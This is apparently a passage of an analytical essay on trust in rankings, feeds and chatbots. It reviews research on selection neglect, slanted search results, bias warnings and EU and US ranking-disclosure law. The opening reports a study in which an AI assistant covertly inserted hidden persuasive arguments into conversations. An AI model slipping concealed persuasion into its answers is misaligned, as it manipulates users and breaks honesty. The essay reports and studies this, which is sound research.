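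It is less clear whether influence builds up in the same person. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the hidden argument's effect grew from week to week. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. But participants encountered it only two or three times on average. Effects did accumulate in Glickman and Sharot's work with a biased program. Epstein's institute also reports that they accumulate with repeated exposure to slanted content.

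A ranking also has more opportunities to persuade than a chatbot that has to wait for a suitable subject. Every product search in a shop has a first result, and a feed can show political posts to people who never asked about politics. A general search engine is more limited, since a slant in its results about basic income affects only people who search for basic income. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, about seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved several political opinions by around five percentage points. That shift was larger than the hidden argument's, although the opinions and platforms were different.

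A ranking that almost nobody notices would probably drive away fewer users than the assistant, so a company could keep it in place for longer. People who had received the assistant's hidden arguments were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, even though its approach was restrained.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, warns that turning this ability into meaningful influence may be difficult. Velez and colleagues' results support both arguments for conversation, but they are less reassuring about rankings, where the concern is a small effect on many people. Even with 2,566 people in their final comparison, Velez and colleagues couldn't tell a one-point shift in support from no shift,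 and they say an effect of that size could matter in a close election.

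## Is it a mistake to question a ranking less than a person?

People may be right to question a ranking less than they question a salesperson, because nobody has time to investigate every source. For simple facts, it is sensible to trust a search engine without much checking. But when someone sees only part of the evidence, the selection can mislead her even if every item is true, whether software or a person chose the items.

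### The case for relaxing

Users came to trust search engines because the search engines worked. After years of looking up things like a zoo's opening hours, where she would soon notice a wrong answer, a user has better evidence of a search engine's competence than of the competence of most people she might ask.

A ranking can also draw on more judgement than any one adviser has. In 2006 Christophe Heintz, one of Sperber's co-authors, described search engines as systems that assess information by combining the work of many people. When a search engine counts links as votes, each vote comes from someone who thought a page worth pointing to. A user who opened pages at random would lose the benefit of those judgements.

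Organisations can take over much of the checking too, according to *Institutions of Epistemic Vigilance*, a paper on the newspaper press. Its example is a report that the police suspect a businessman of murdering his partner. A witness talks to the police, whose spokesperson briefs a reporter. The reporter looks for photographs, camera footage and more witnesses. An editor then looks for inconsistencies and asks whether the evidence supports the story, and the editor-in-chief decides whether to publish it. Readers could never do all this themselves, but they only have to judge whether the newspaper is reliable, not every witness and official behind every story.

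The paper adds that search engines arguably do some of this checking too. But it also says that something an institution does is its function only if doing it helps the institution survive. Some newspapers became careful about facts because enough readers wanted reliable news and would pay for it. Rankings differ in how much their survival depends on accuracy. A search engine that stopped finding correct answers would lose users, so accuracy about simple facts helps keep it in business. A feed that ranks posts by predicted replies stays in business by getting replies, whether or not the posts are true.

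Even in the story of Mr V., the last step is an algorithm selecting who is shown the report. The newsroom checks whether the report is accurate, but not which other accurate reports the reader never sees.

### What content checks can stop

Hugo Mercier gives a different reason not to worry in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that people compare what they hear with what they already believe, and mostly reject what doesn't fit unless it comes with good arguments or from a source they have reason to trust. Propaganda and advertising therefore tend to fail when they contradict those beliefs. These checks apply to the claim itself, so they work whoever is behind it. A reader who never thinks about a ranking could still disbelieve the top pages.

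Some of the evidence on slanted rankings and chatbots supports him. In Epstein and Robertson's online experiment, slanted search results had about half as much effect on people who knew something about the candidates as on people who knew little. When Velez and colleagues' assistant made hidden arguments against voters' own views on basic income, the voters hardly changed their minds.

But content checks protect people least where rankings seem to influence them most. Someone with no opinion about two foreign politicians, or about forty back-pain remedies, has few beliefs that a claim could contradict. Content checks also can't supply a true claim that is missing from what someone reads, though they can expose a false claim or a bad argument in it.

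### True facts, misleading selection

Suppose the woman with back pain is considering a remedy that is equally likely to be good or bad. She could learn ten equally important facts about it. Seven of them are favourable if the remedy is good, and four if it is bad. The shop's page shows her three of these facts, all favourable.

If the software picked the three facts at random, the chance that all of them would be favourable is:

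good remedy: 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 = 29.2 per cent

bad remedy: 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8 = 3.3 per cent

The first chance is 8.75 times the second, so the odds that the remedy is good are now 8.75 to 1, a probability of about 90 per cent.

But suppose the software always picks favourable facts. Even a bad remedy has four of them, so she would have seen three favourable facts whether the remedy was good or bad. They give her no reason to think the remedy is good, and the odds stay at 1 to 1. Her evidence is filtered, meaning that whether she sees a fact depends on which conclusion it supports.

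Checking the content can't reveal this. She could look up each fact and find it true. The facts fit together and fit what she already knows about medicines. If she visited three other shops with the same kind of software, they would all seem to confirm that the remedy was good.

Filtering can also help her. If the software shows favourable facts when most facts are favourable, and unfavourable ones otherwise, the same three facts prove that the remedy is good.

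| How the software picks three facts | Chance that all are favourable if the remedy is good | Chance if it is bad | Odds that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.2% | 3.3% | 8.75 to 1 |
| Always favourable facts | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| Facts that match the overall balance | 100% | 0% | Certain |

Even a slight suspicion should make her much less confident. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the software picks only favourable facts, and a 90 per cent chance that it picks at random, the odds fall from 8.75:1 to about 2.8:1. If she thinks the two are equally likely, they fall to 1.25:1. The odds fall so far because three favourable facts in a row are themselves a sign of filtering.

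These figures depend on the rule for picking facts, not on whether a program or a shop assistant follows it. If both always mention the good points, she should give neither any weight.

She can recover some of the missing information by asking for more facts. A bad remedy has only four favourable facts, so a fifth would prove that this one was good. She could also search for faults. A good remedy has three and a bad one six, so a fourth would prove that this one was bad. This is easier with a search engine than with a shop assistant on commission, because she can type another query. It is harder with a feed, because she didn't ask it a question. Real products don't have a known number of equally important facts, so she couldn't calculate exact odds for them, but looking for faults would still help.

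### Do people allow for what they can't see?

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people correct for selection when they know exactly how it works. In a laboratory at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants had to estimate the average of the six and could earn more for a closer estimate. They first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show.

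Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. In one task, the first number was 150, and those who guessed "above 100" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers had to be below 100, where the possible numbers average 70. Counting each as 70 lowers the best estimate to 110.

A control group of 38 people saw a 70 on the screen for each missing number, and their average estimate was 109.8. The 74 people who had to allow for the missing numbers on their own gave an average estimate of 119.4, about halfway between the right answer and the average of the visible numbers.

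Enke scored this neglect from 0, for someone who fully accounted for the missing numbers, to 1, for someone who just averaged the visible ones.

| Version of the task | Participants | Average neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 | 0.49 |
| Original, repeated with other people | 75 | 0.50 |
| With a hint to pay attention to the missing numbers | 72 | 0.30 |
| With only two possible numbers, 70 and 130 | 75 | 0.13 |

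Participants were split in a way these averages don't show, with about 60 per cent mostly making either the correct allowance or none at all. Few seem to have struggled with the arithmetic, since nearly 80 per cent gave the right answer when Enke asked for the likely average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it.

Many participants apparently didn't think of the missing numbers. The hint gave them no new information, yet it removed a good part of the neglect. Harder sums increased it. In one version, the numbers above 100 were awkward numbers such as 104 and 148, but every missing number was still a 70 for anyone who had guessed "above 100". Average neglect was more than 0.2 higher than in the version with only two possible numbers, although people spent longer on the task. They were probably too busy averaging the numbers on the screen to think about the missing ones, just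 as a shopper might be too busy comparing forty labels.

Another 75 people first did six practice tasks and learned the true averages and what their estimates would have earned them. They showed no sign of doing better on the next eight tasks.

Enke's participants knew that the computer was hiding numbers, how many, and usually whether they were above or below 100. Someone reading a real results page knows none of this, although she can look for what is missing.

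People also neglect selection when nobody is hiding anything. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game in which people could learn from others' results. Investors choose projects that look promising, so the visible results come mostly from the better projects. Anyone who takes these results as typical will be too optimistic about the rest. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because their choices made the visible results look even better. A similar problem could arise with feeds, because the better a system is at finding posts that people react to, the less its selection resembles everything posted.

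### Does a visible motive help?

The selector in Enke's experiment was a computer, which had no motive to mislead anyone. If vigilance is mainly a defence against other people's interests, people might do better when the selector is a person who wants something from them.

In theory, such a person shouldn't be able to hide bad news. Suppose restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 5 and can choose whether to display them. Restaurants with a 5 will display theirs. Customers can then infer that a restaurant with no score on display has at most a 4, which gives restaurants with a 4 a reason to display theirs too. The same reasoning applies to those with a 3 and then a 2, until only restaurants with a 1 don't display their score. Customers should therefore assume that a missing score is a 1.

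Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this reasoning with a game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were correct. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information, even though the senders were people with a reason to hide bad news.

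Feedback appears to have helped more here than in Enke's experiment, perhaps because "silence means bad news" is easier to learn than how far to adjust an average.

People also neglect selection in advertising, where the advertiser's motive is obvious. Enke cites a 2009 paper by Koehler and Mercer on selection neglect in mutual fund advertisements.

None of these studies compares the same selection with and without a visible motive, so they don't establish whether seeing a motive makes people somewhat better at correcting for selection. Enke's task could test this if some participants were told that the computer's owner earned more when participants guessed high. But a visible motive is not a complete remedy. If shoppers also fail to allow for what a salesperson leaves out, treating software as warily as they treat people would not fully protect them.

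### Can anyone trust a ranking?

Many philosophers think people can trust only agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only things with wills, because nothing else can have goodwill. Jones counts firms as having wills. On this view, a user could trust or distrust the company that runs a ranking, but could only rely on the ranking itself.

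Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a second kind of trust, which people can have in objects. It means relying on something without asking whether it will do its job, and being disposed not to reopen the question. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope. A beginner halfway up a wall relies on the rope just as much but can't stop worrying about it. Nguyen discovered how much he had trusted other drivers when one of them hit his car head-on. Afterwards he thought no worse of the average driver and still had to rely on other drivers, but he could no longer stop thinking about them.

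Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because their attention is limited, and settling some questions frees them to think about others. Coliva (2025) gives trust a more basic role in *Hinge trust*, arguing that people have to trust their senses, objects and surroundings, as well as other people, before they can form any justified beliefs.

Nguyen's account also explains how someone can be cynical about a feed and still be influenced by it. A person who trusts a source, in his sense, doesn't question its particular answers but may still doubt the source in general. He imagines a researcher, Esi, who studies how unreliable memory is but doesn't question her own memory of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, a user can complain about "the algorithm" and still accept each list it produces.

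The back-pain example shows that a user can trust software to do one thing and use it for another. Nguyen says people trust Google Search to organise its results by relevance. The three favourable facts about the remedy are all relevant, so the shop's software has done that job. The shopper goes wrong when she treats those facts as a fair sample.

A ranking's failure is also harder to notice than a rope's. Nguyen describes climbers who train themselves to trust their equipment by deliberately falling, repeatedly, until they stop worrying. If the rope didn't hold, they would know at once. The shopper can't test a ranking this way, because a profitable remedy that works fairly well feels much the same as the best one.

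Some philosophers, such as Sanford Goldberg, respond that people who feel let down by a product are really holding its designers to account. Nguyen replies that designers no longer fully understand some of the machine learning systems they build. That is a good reason to think about such a system separately from its makers, but also a reason to question it more.

Narayanan and De Cremer, who apply Regina Rini's idea of "bent testimony" to search engines, argue that people wrongly infer "what this page says is true" from "this page is useful to you". Google encourages the confusion by describing its rankings sometimes in terms of usefulness and relevance, and sometimes in terms of trustworthiness. The shopper similarly infers "this remedy is good" from "these facts are worth reading".

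They also imagine a website called Xoogle, which sends each visitor to a random page, to show that using a search engine involves more than relying on the people who write the pages. Xoogle would be useless for finding a zoo. But if it happened to show the shopper three random facts about the remedy and all were favourable, those facts would be far better evidence than three favourable ones chosen by the shop.

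Thinking of a ranking as testimony could make her ask whether its source is competent and honest, which would help. But it could also lead her to look for a lie when the shop hasn't told one.

The philosophers Boaz Miller and Isaac Record argued in 2013 that people who rely on filtered information have a responsibility to find out, as far as the tools available to them allow, whether it is biased or incomplete. In their view, a belief based on such information would be more justified if the person knew how the filter worked or had also consulted other sources.

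This account fits the example best because both of its remedies address what went wrong. If the shopper knew the rule for picking facts, she would know whether the odds were 8.75 to 1 or 1 to 1. Another source that used a different rule could give her some of the seven facts she hasn't seen. But companies often keep their rules secret, and she may not know which sources share them. Tanya de Villiers-Botha argues that users are therefore mostly blameless for false beliefs they acquire through Google. This is compatible with Miller and Record's argument, since a person can hold a poorly justified belief without being at fault.

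### When unquestioning reliance is reasonable

A user can reasonably stop questioning a ranking if she would later notice its errors and its objective matches what she wants. A search for a zoo's opening hours meets both conditions. The company that runs the search engine benefits from giving her the right hours, and if they are wrong, she will find out when she gets to the zoo.

Visible errors alone are not enough. The woman with back pain will notice if a remedy doesn't work, and she can stop buying from the shop. This discourages the shop from promoting useless products, but the shop can still promote the more expensive of two remedies that work, because she is unlikely to try both.

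A ranking can also be unreliable when its operator and users want the same thing. Suppose a charity that wants to give readers accurate health information ranks pages purely by how accurate its software predicts they are. Back pain often improves without treatment, so if the software promotes a useless exercise, many readers will recover and recommend it. Neither the charity nor its readers will easily discover the error.

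Slanted search results about politics often fail the first condition. Someone who comes to prefer Julia Gillard after reading the top six pages is unlikely to learn from later experience that those pages were a poor sample. A feed ranked by predicted reactions can fail both conditions, because it may show people posts they would rather not see and leave them with beliefs they never get a chance to test.

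It is a mistake to question a ranking less than a person who would select the same things for the same reason. A list sorted by profit deserves as much suspicion as a shop assistant who earns a commission. A search for opening hours needs less suspicion, and treating every list like a sales pitch would waste attention that people need when they decide what to buy or form opinions.

The second condition is harder for a user to check than the first. She learns that an answer was wrong when she finds a gate locked, but she may use a ranking for a long time without learning what the company tuned it to do.

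## Does disclosure make people more sceptical?

Objective disclosure means telling users what a system is tuned to maximise, such as a shop's profit, when they can't tell for themselves. Companies can also disclose only that software made the list, that a seller paid for the first item, or that the list leans toward one side. Warnings about which way a system leans have had the largest effects in experiments. General warnings do little, and some explanations make people less careful. Hardly anyone has tested objective disclosure itself.

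### Alerts on a slanted search page

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, added alerts to the earlier experiments on slanted search results. Shortly before Britain's 2015 general election, they recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries, most of them American. The method was the same as before, with David Cameron and Ed Miliband as the candidates and 15 pages favouring each. A third of the participants saw the pages favouring Cameron first, a third saw those favouring Miliband first, and the rest saw the two sets alternate.

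The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of three levels of alert. Some saw no alert. Others saw a banner with a caution symbol and a statement of which candidate the ranking favoured. The rest saw the same banner, plus a mark beside each result showing which candidate that page favoured.

| | No alert | Banner | Banner and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote manipulation power | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
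| Net gain for the favoured candidate, in percentage points | 19 | 11 | 6.5 |
| People who noticed the slant | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Vote manipulation power among those who noticed | 67.9% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Vote manipulation power among those who didn't | 36.8% | 23.6% | 13.3% |

Among people who saw no alert, those who noticed the slant moved much further toward the favoured candidate than those who didn't, and this time the difference was statistically significant. But only about 65 people noticed, and, as in the earlier experiments, they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

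The alerts also protected people who didn't seem to notice the slant. Among them, vote manipulation power fell from 36.8 to 13.3 per cent with the most detailed alert. This may be because the researchers again counted people as noticing the slant only if they said it had bothered them. Someone who had just read a banner about it might have taken it into account without being bothered.

The banner and the marks seem to have worked differently. People who saw only the banner did not differ significantly in clicks or reading time from people who saw no alert. They probably read much the same pages but gave them less weight. The marks changed what people read. Clicks and reading time rose sharply at the sixteenth result, where the marks switched from one candidate to the other.

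The votes show a similar difference. Of the 800 people who saw a slanted ranking without an alert, 182 switched to the favoured candidate and 29 switched away. With the banner, 120 switched to the favoured candidate and 32 switched away, so the banner mainly stopped people from being won over. With the marks, 102 switched to the favoured candidate and 50 switched away. Epstein and colleagues attribute the movement away to reactance, the tendency to resist attempts to limit one's freedom of thought. People may also have found good arguments on the other side once they could see where to look.

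Only the alternating order removed the effect entirely. In the group that saw it without an alert, 52 of 400 people switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron. The share of people who changed their minds was almost as large as in the slanted groups, but the changes mostly cancelled out. Alternating results protects people without requiring them to be sceptical, but it needs two identifiable sides, which a shop with forty back-pain remedies doesn't have.

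These conditions made it easier for alerts to work. The researchers knew which way the ranking leaned because they had slanted it themselves, using pages that independent raters had scored. They propose a browser extension that would detect slant automatically, but it would sometimes be wrong. Participants also searched only once, so nobody knows whether they would still heed a banner after seeing it many times.

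### A warning that a chatbot favours the other party

A general warning would be easier to write, because nobody would have to work out which way a system leans. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, compared the two kinds of warning. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view that most academic economists share.

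Before the conversation, one group read nothing. A second read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to correct this, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A fourth also read about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

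The general warning had no detectable effect. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale among people who had read nothing, by 0.93 among those who read about the training data, and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The fullest warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (margin of error 16 to 40 per cent), and the shorter one by 23 per cent.

DiGiuseppe and Robison expected that people might use the warning as an excuse to stop listening, but the transcripts show little sign of this. People who received the fullest warning wrote and argued more. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, doubts about the source seem to have made people check the content harder, although they may have been looking mainly for ways to defend what they already believed.

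The extra scrutiny did not make people more accurate. Without a warning, 34.4 per cent gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22.1 per cent after the fullest warning. Republicans read that the chatbot leaned left, while Democrats read that the same chatbot leaned right, and the effects on the two groups did not differ significantly. People responded to the bias they had read about, whether or not it affected the conversation. A rival could use such a warning to discredit a system that was giving good advice.

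Warning people which way a system leans doesn't always work, either. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people that a writing assistant was biased, its suggestions changed their opinions as much as they did without the warning. Even after a warning, someone accepting a few words at a time may find less to argue with than someone debating a chatbot, who already has an opponent to answer.

### When people know and still go along

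In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar, each with help from a human adviser who had seen the jar more clearly. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers who benefited from high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose that interest. The people they advised allowed for only some of the exaggeration and ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

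Testing could lead a company to promote sponsored products more heavily after it adds a disclosure, even though software has no conscience for the disclosure to ease. Suppose a "Sponsored" label makes shoppers slightly less likely to buy the labelled products. The company might then find in an A/B test that it can recover the lost sales by placing those products higher or showing more of them. An experiment that adds a label to a fixed ranking would miss this response.

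Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later found that disclosure can make people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. Someone who rejects advice after hearing about the adviser's commission may seem to be accusing the adviser of dishonesty, or refusing to help them earn the commission. The pressure weakened when people could decide in private. A shopper who skips the top result offends nobody, so in this respect disclosure should work better for a ranking than for a salesperson.

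Defaults often keep their effect after people learn about them. In a 2015 study, Loewenstein and colleagues gave people forms about the medical care they would want near the end of life, with one answer already selected. Telling people about the default barely reduced its influence. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found in 2018 that a default contribution to climate protection still raised donations when people read that it might influence them and why it was there.

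These results don't necessarily mean the disclosures failed. Someone may know that a default favours donation and be happy to donate, and a shopper may see the word "Sponsored" and like the product anyway. To tell informed agreement from inattention, researchers need to know what each person would have chosen without the influence, and most studies of defaults can't establish that for individuals.

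### Explanations that reassure

A company can also explain its ranking in a way that makes people trust it more. In *The impact of online platform transparency of information on consumers’ choices*, Veltri, Lupiáñez-Villanueva and colleagues (2020) had 1,600 people in Germany, Poland, Spain and Britain choose repeatedly between two restaurants on mock search pages. Some pages described the results as ordered by popularity, some described them as alphabetical, and others gave no explanation.

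An explanation that mentioned popularity more than doubled the odds that people would choose a restaurant. If two restaurants were otherwise equal, people would choose the one with this explanation about 68 per cent of the time. Moving a restaurant from third place to first had a smaller effect, equivalent to people choosing it about 60 per cent of the time. Saying that the order was alphabetical slightly reduced the odds.

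Veltri and colleagues conclude that transparency benefits both consumers and platforms because it increases trust and sales. But although people were more willing to choose a restaurant, that doesn't show they chose better. They probably took popularity as a sign of quality, which it may not be. The word "popularity" also leaves out how a company measures it and whether anyone can pay to influence it.

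Another of their experiments, with a different 1,600 people, shows that a disclosure's effect depends on what it includes. Learning that a phone came from an outside trader made people less likely to choose it. When the notice added that buyers from a trader have certain consumer rights, people became more likely to choose the phone than if they had read nothing about the seller. A company that can choose its own wording therefore has a reason to disclose reassuring facts and omit worrying ones.

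Explanations of individual recommendations, such as "because you liked this author", can also be true and still mislead, just as three favourable facts about a remedy can. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023) cites earlier research in which some kinds of explanation led users to overestimate or underestimate how much they would like an item.

### Disclosing the objective

An ideal experiment would show everyone the same list, but tell some people that the shop had ranked it to maximise revenue and others that the shop had ranked it to fit their needs. No well-known experiment does quite this. The nearest large one is a British government study by the Behavioural Insights Team, *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice* (Human and Jones, 2024). In it, 8,009 people shopped for headphones on a mock website with 432 products. They first stated their budget and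 the features they wanted, so the researchers could calculate which product suited each of them best.

One ranking was designed for customers and put the best matches first. A commercial ranking promoted more expensive products that still broadly matched what people had asked for. Of those who saw the customer ranking, 19 per cent chose their best match, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who saw the commercial one. People overspent by an average of £7.96 with the commercial ranking and £3.41 with the customer ranking.

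Some people saw a banner above the ranking designed for customers, saying that the website had ordered the results "based on what you were looking for". This reassuring disclosure made no significant difference to what they chose or how much they spent. Nobody saw a banner describing the commercial ranking's purpose before choosing, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a worrying disclosure about a bad ranking.

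After participants had chosen, the researchers explained how their ranking worked. People's opinions of the commercial ranking became more negative, while they tended to see the ranking designed for customers as fair and trustworthy. So people object to a commercial objective once they know about it. But they weren't spending real money, and disapproving of a ranking afterwards is easier than resisting it while shopping. Even after the explanation, only 40 to 50 per cent said they could have recognised the ranking method from the results.

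The study also tested "Sponsored" labels on three products near the top of the commercial ranking. Thirty per cent of people chose a product in one of these positions when the labels were shown, compared with 38 per cent when they were not. Yet the labels had no significant effect on how much people spent or how well their choices matched their preferences. People who avoided a labelled product still had to pick from a list that favoured expensive ones. A menu that let people sort by price made no significant difference either.

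Explaining how a ranking works had a clearer effect in an experiment on Amazon's Buy Box, which preselects one seller when several offer the same product. In *Taming Tech Giants' Algorithms*, Boldrini (2026) reports that Italian users who learned how the Buy Box worked were more willing to look at other offers and relied less on the preselected one, without spending more time. Among users who received no information, more than 80 per cent never looked at another offer. The full explanation also included the fact that competing sellers had deals available, so it is hard to know whether users became suspicious of Amazon or simply learned that they had alternatives.

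People might also work out an algorithm's objective from experience. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with 284 Americans, who chose from lists of ten lotteries that could pay $0, $5 or $10. Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk. Two algorithms, which participants knew only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", then ranked the lotteries. One ranked them by their value to that person, and the other by that value minus what the lottery would cost the platform. Suppose a cautious person likes a guaranteed $5 as much as a gamble that pays $6 on average. The second algorithm would rank the guaranteed $5 higher, because it costs the platform a dollar less on average.

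Over ten rounds with each algorithm, people chose the top lottery 44.6 per cent of the time when the lotteries were ranked for their benefit and 21.3 per cent when they were ranked partly for the platform's. They still lost an average of 70 cents in expected winnings per round with the platform's algorithm. Scepticism could explain why people chose the top lottery less often, but they might also have compared the lotteries and ignored their order. The page showed the chance of every prize, so someone who did this would choose the top lottery less often when it was worse.

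Participants could then pay up to a dollar to improve their chance of getting the algorithm they preferred for the last ten rounds. On average, they offered 14 cents for the one that served their interests, but their offers were only weakly related to how much they stood to gain from it. They seem to have had a vague sense that one list was better without knowing how much better. Most online shoppers have even less information, because shopping pages don't show the odds that they will be satisfied with a product.

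Schleef's design would suit a direct test of disclosing a ranking's objective. Researchers could label some lists "ordered to suit you" or "ordered to reduce what we pay you" and leave others unlabelled. Swapping the labels on some lists would show whether people responded to the label or to the quality of the list. Since the researchers would know each person's tastes, they could also check whether scepticism led to better choices. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest it might not.

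### Knowing what to do about it

A disclosure can make someone suspicious without telling her how to correct for the influence. The types of disclosure differ on both points.

| What the user learns | Does it make people suspicious? | Does it help them correct for the influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Software or an AI produced this | Inconsistently | No |
| Someone paid for this item | Sometimes, if they notice the label | Partly: they can skip the item, but the rest of the list stays the same |
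| The system leans this way | Often, but not with writing suggestions | Yes, if they can also find the other side |
| The system maximises this | Probably, if the objective is commercial, but the effect on choices is almost untested | Only if they can work out what the objective does to the list |

A reader who learns that an AI wrote a message doesn't know whether to believe it more or less as a result. This may be why labelling messages as AI-written made little difference to persuasion in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment and had opposite effects in other studies. Knowing which way a message is slanted is more useful. A reader who knows that a page favours Cameron can discount its praise of him, although she could still discount it too much or too little.

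People can know a ranking system's objective and still not know which way it steers them. A shopper who reads "We rank by profit" learns why the shop would steer her, but not which remedies have the highest margins. A reader who sees "We rank posts by predicted replies" learns even less, because the effect on her politics depends on which posts people reply to, and even the engineers may not know what that effect is. In both cases it would help to disclose how the objective changes the list as well, for example that the top ten remedies cost 30 per cent more than the average.

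Even complete knowledge of a selection rule may not be enough, as Enke's experiments with hidden numbers showed. The marks in Epstein and colleagues' experiment helped people more because they showed where to find what the ranking had pushed down.

A recommender can do something similar by giving reasons against its own suggestions. In *Why should I not follow you?* (2020), 31 undergraduates compared a system that gave only reasons for its recommendations with one that also gave reasons against them. After seeing the reasons against, 45 per cent changed their choices. Most also agreed that such reasons increased their trust in the system. The study was very small, and some people may have changed their choices just because they had a second look. A shop could also abuse the method by disclosing trivial drawbacks of its most profitable products and serious drawbacks of everything else. Shoppers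 would need a source that the shop doesn't control to judge whether it had selected the drawbacks fairly.

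## What must ranking systems disclose today?

Companies that rank products and posts must disclose a lot about their ranking systems, but seldom the systems' objective. European law mostly requires them to disclose the factors behind a ranking and whether anyone has paid for a place in it. American rules also require disclosure of payment and, in New York, of the use of personal data to set prices. Only China's rules explicitly require companies to publish the purpose of their recommendations.

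Suppose an online marketplace takes a 10 per cent commission on every sale and tunes its product feed to raise revenue per visit. For each product, its software multiplies the commission by the chance that the visitor will buy the product, then puts the product with the highest result first. The woman with back pain opens the feed, and the software has two products to rank.

| | Heat gel, $10 | Back belt, $40 |
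|---|---|---|
| Commission on a sale | $1 | $4 |
| Chance that she buys it, judging by her history | 20% | 8% |
| Expected revenue, using her history | $0.20 | $0.32 |
| Chance that an average visitor buys it | 15% | 6% |
| Expected revenue, ignoring her history | $0.15 | $0.24 |

She is more than twice as likely to buy the gel, but the marketplace lists the belt first because it earns four times as much from each belt sale, and it doesn't disclose this on the page.

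### The factors behind a ranking

Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to set out "the main parameters used in their recommender systems" in their terms and conditions. The terms must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. The smallest companies are exempt. The requirement also doesn't apply to a retailer that sells only its own stock, because the law defines an online platform as a service that publishes material from other people, such as sellers.

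Whether the shopper would learn about revenue depends partly on how the marketplace built its software. In the version above, commission is one of two numbers in the formula, so an honest list of the most significant criteria would include it. But engineers could instead train a single model on past visits to predict which ranking earns the most. Its inputs would be data such as prices, clicks and purchases, and revenue would appear only as the training target, so the marketplace could list every input without mentioning revenue.

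It would still have to tell her why some inputs matter more than others. The candid reason would be that those inputs predict its revenue, but it could also truthfully say that they help it show products that people buy.

According to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems* (2021), a stricter draft would have made platforms disclose "the objective of the optimisation" and the relative weight of each parameter. The final text requires neither. Regulators can order the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems, but users won't necessarily see the explanations.

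Sellers have had a similar right since 2020. Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), known as the platform-to-business regulation, requires marketplaces to tell sellers the main parameters of a ranking and why some count more than others. Search engines must publish a description anyone can read. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that this regulation protects only businesses, whereas Article 27 mainly protects consumers. The gel's maker could use the regulation to ask why the belt ranks higher.

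The platform-to-business regulation still appears to be in force, but the European Commission has proposed repealing it as part of a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The legislative tracker BILL lists the package as still under negotiation in October 2026, and reports that some provisions that other laws refer to would remain in force temporarily.

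Those references complicate the repeal. In *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, Göhsl (2026) argues that legislators would first have to renegotiate the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, because that Act relies on the P2B regulation to define services such as search engines. Britain kept its own copy of the ranking rule when it left the EU, and Better Regulation's *Article 5 Ranking* lists it as in force.

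### Payment for a higher place

European consumer law is stricter about payment. Since May 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned companies from showing search results "without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or payment specifically for achieving higher ranking". Accepting a higher commission in return for a better position counts as payment. But the marketplace takes the same 10 per cent from every seller, so the belt's maker has paid nothing for its position and the shopper sees no label.

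The directive also requires marketplaces to explain the main parameters of their search results in a place customers can easily reach from the results page. Customers are more likely to find this explanation than a paragraph in the terms and conditions, but it covers the same kind of information that Article 27 requires.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has addressed paid results through guidance. In 2013 its staff wrote to the main search engines and to a number of shopping, travel and local search sites. They explained that people ordinarily expect results to be ranked by relevance, and that a company may deceive them if it doesn't clearly distinguish paid results. The staff recommended prominent labels along with shading or borders. The letters are not legally binding themselves, but they interpret a legally binding general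 ban on deceptive practices.

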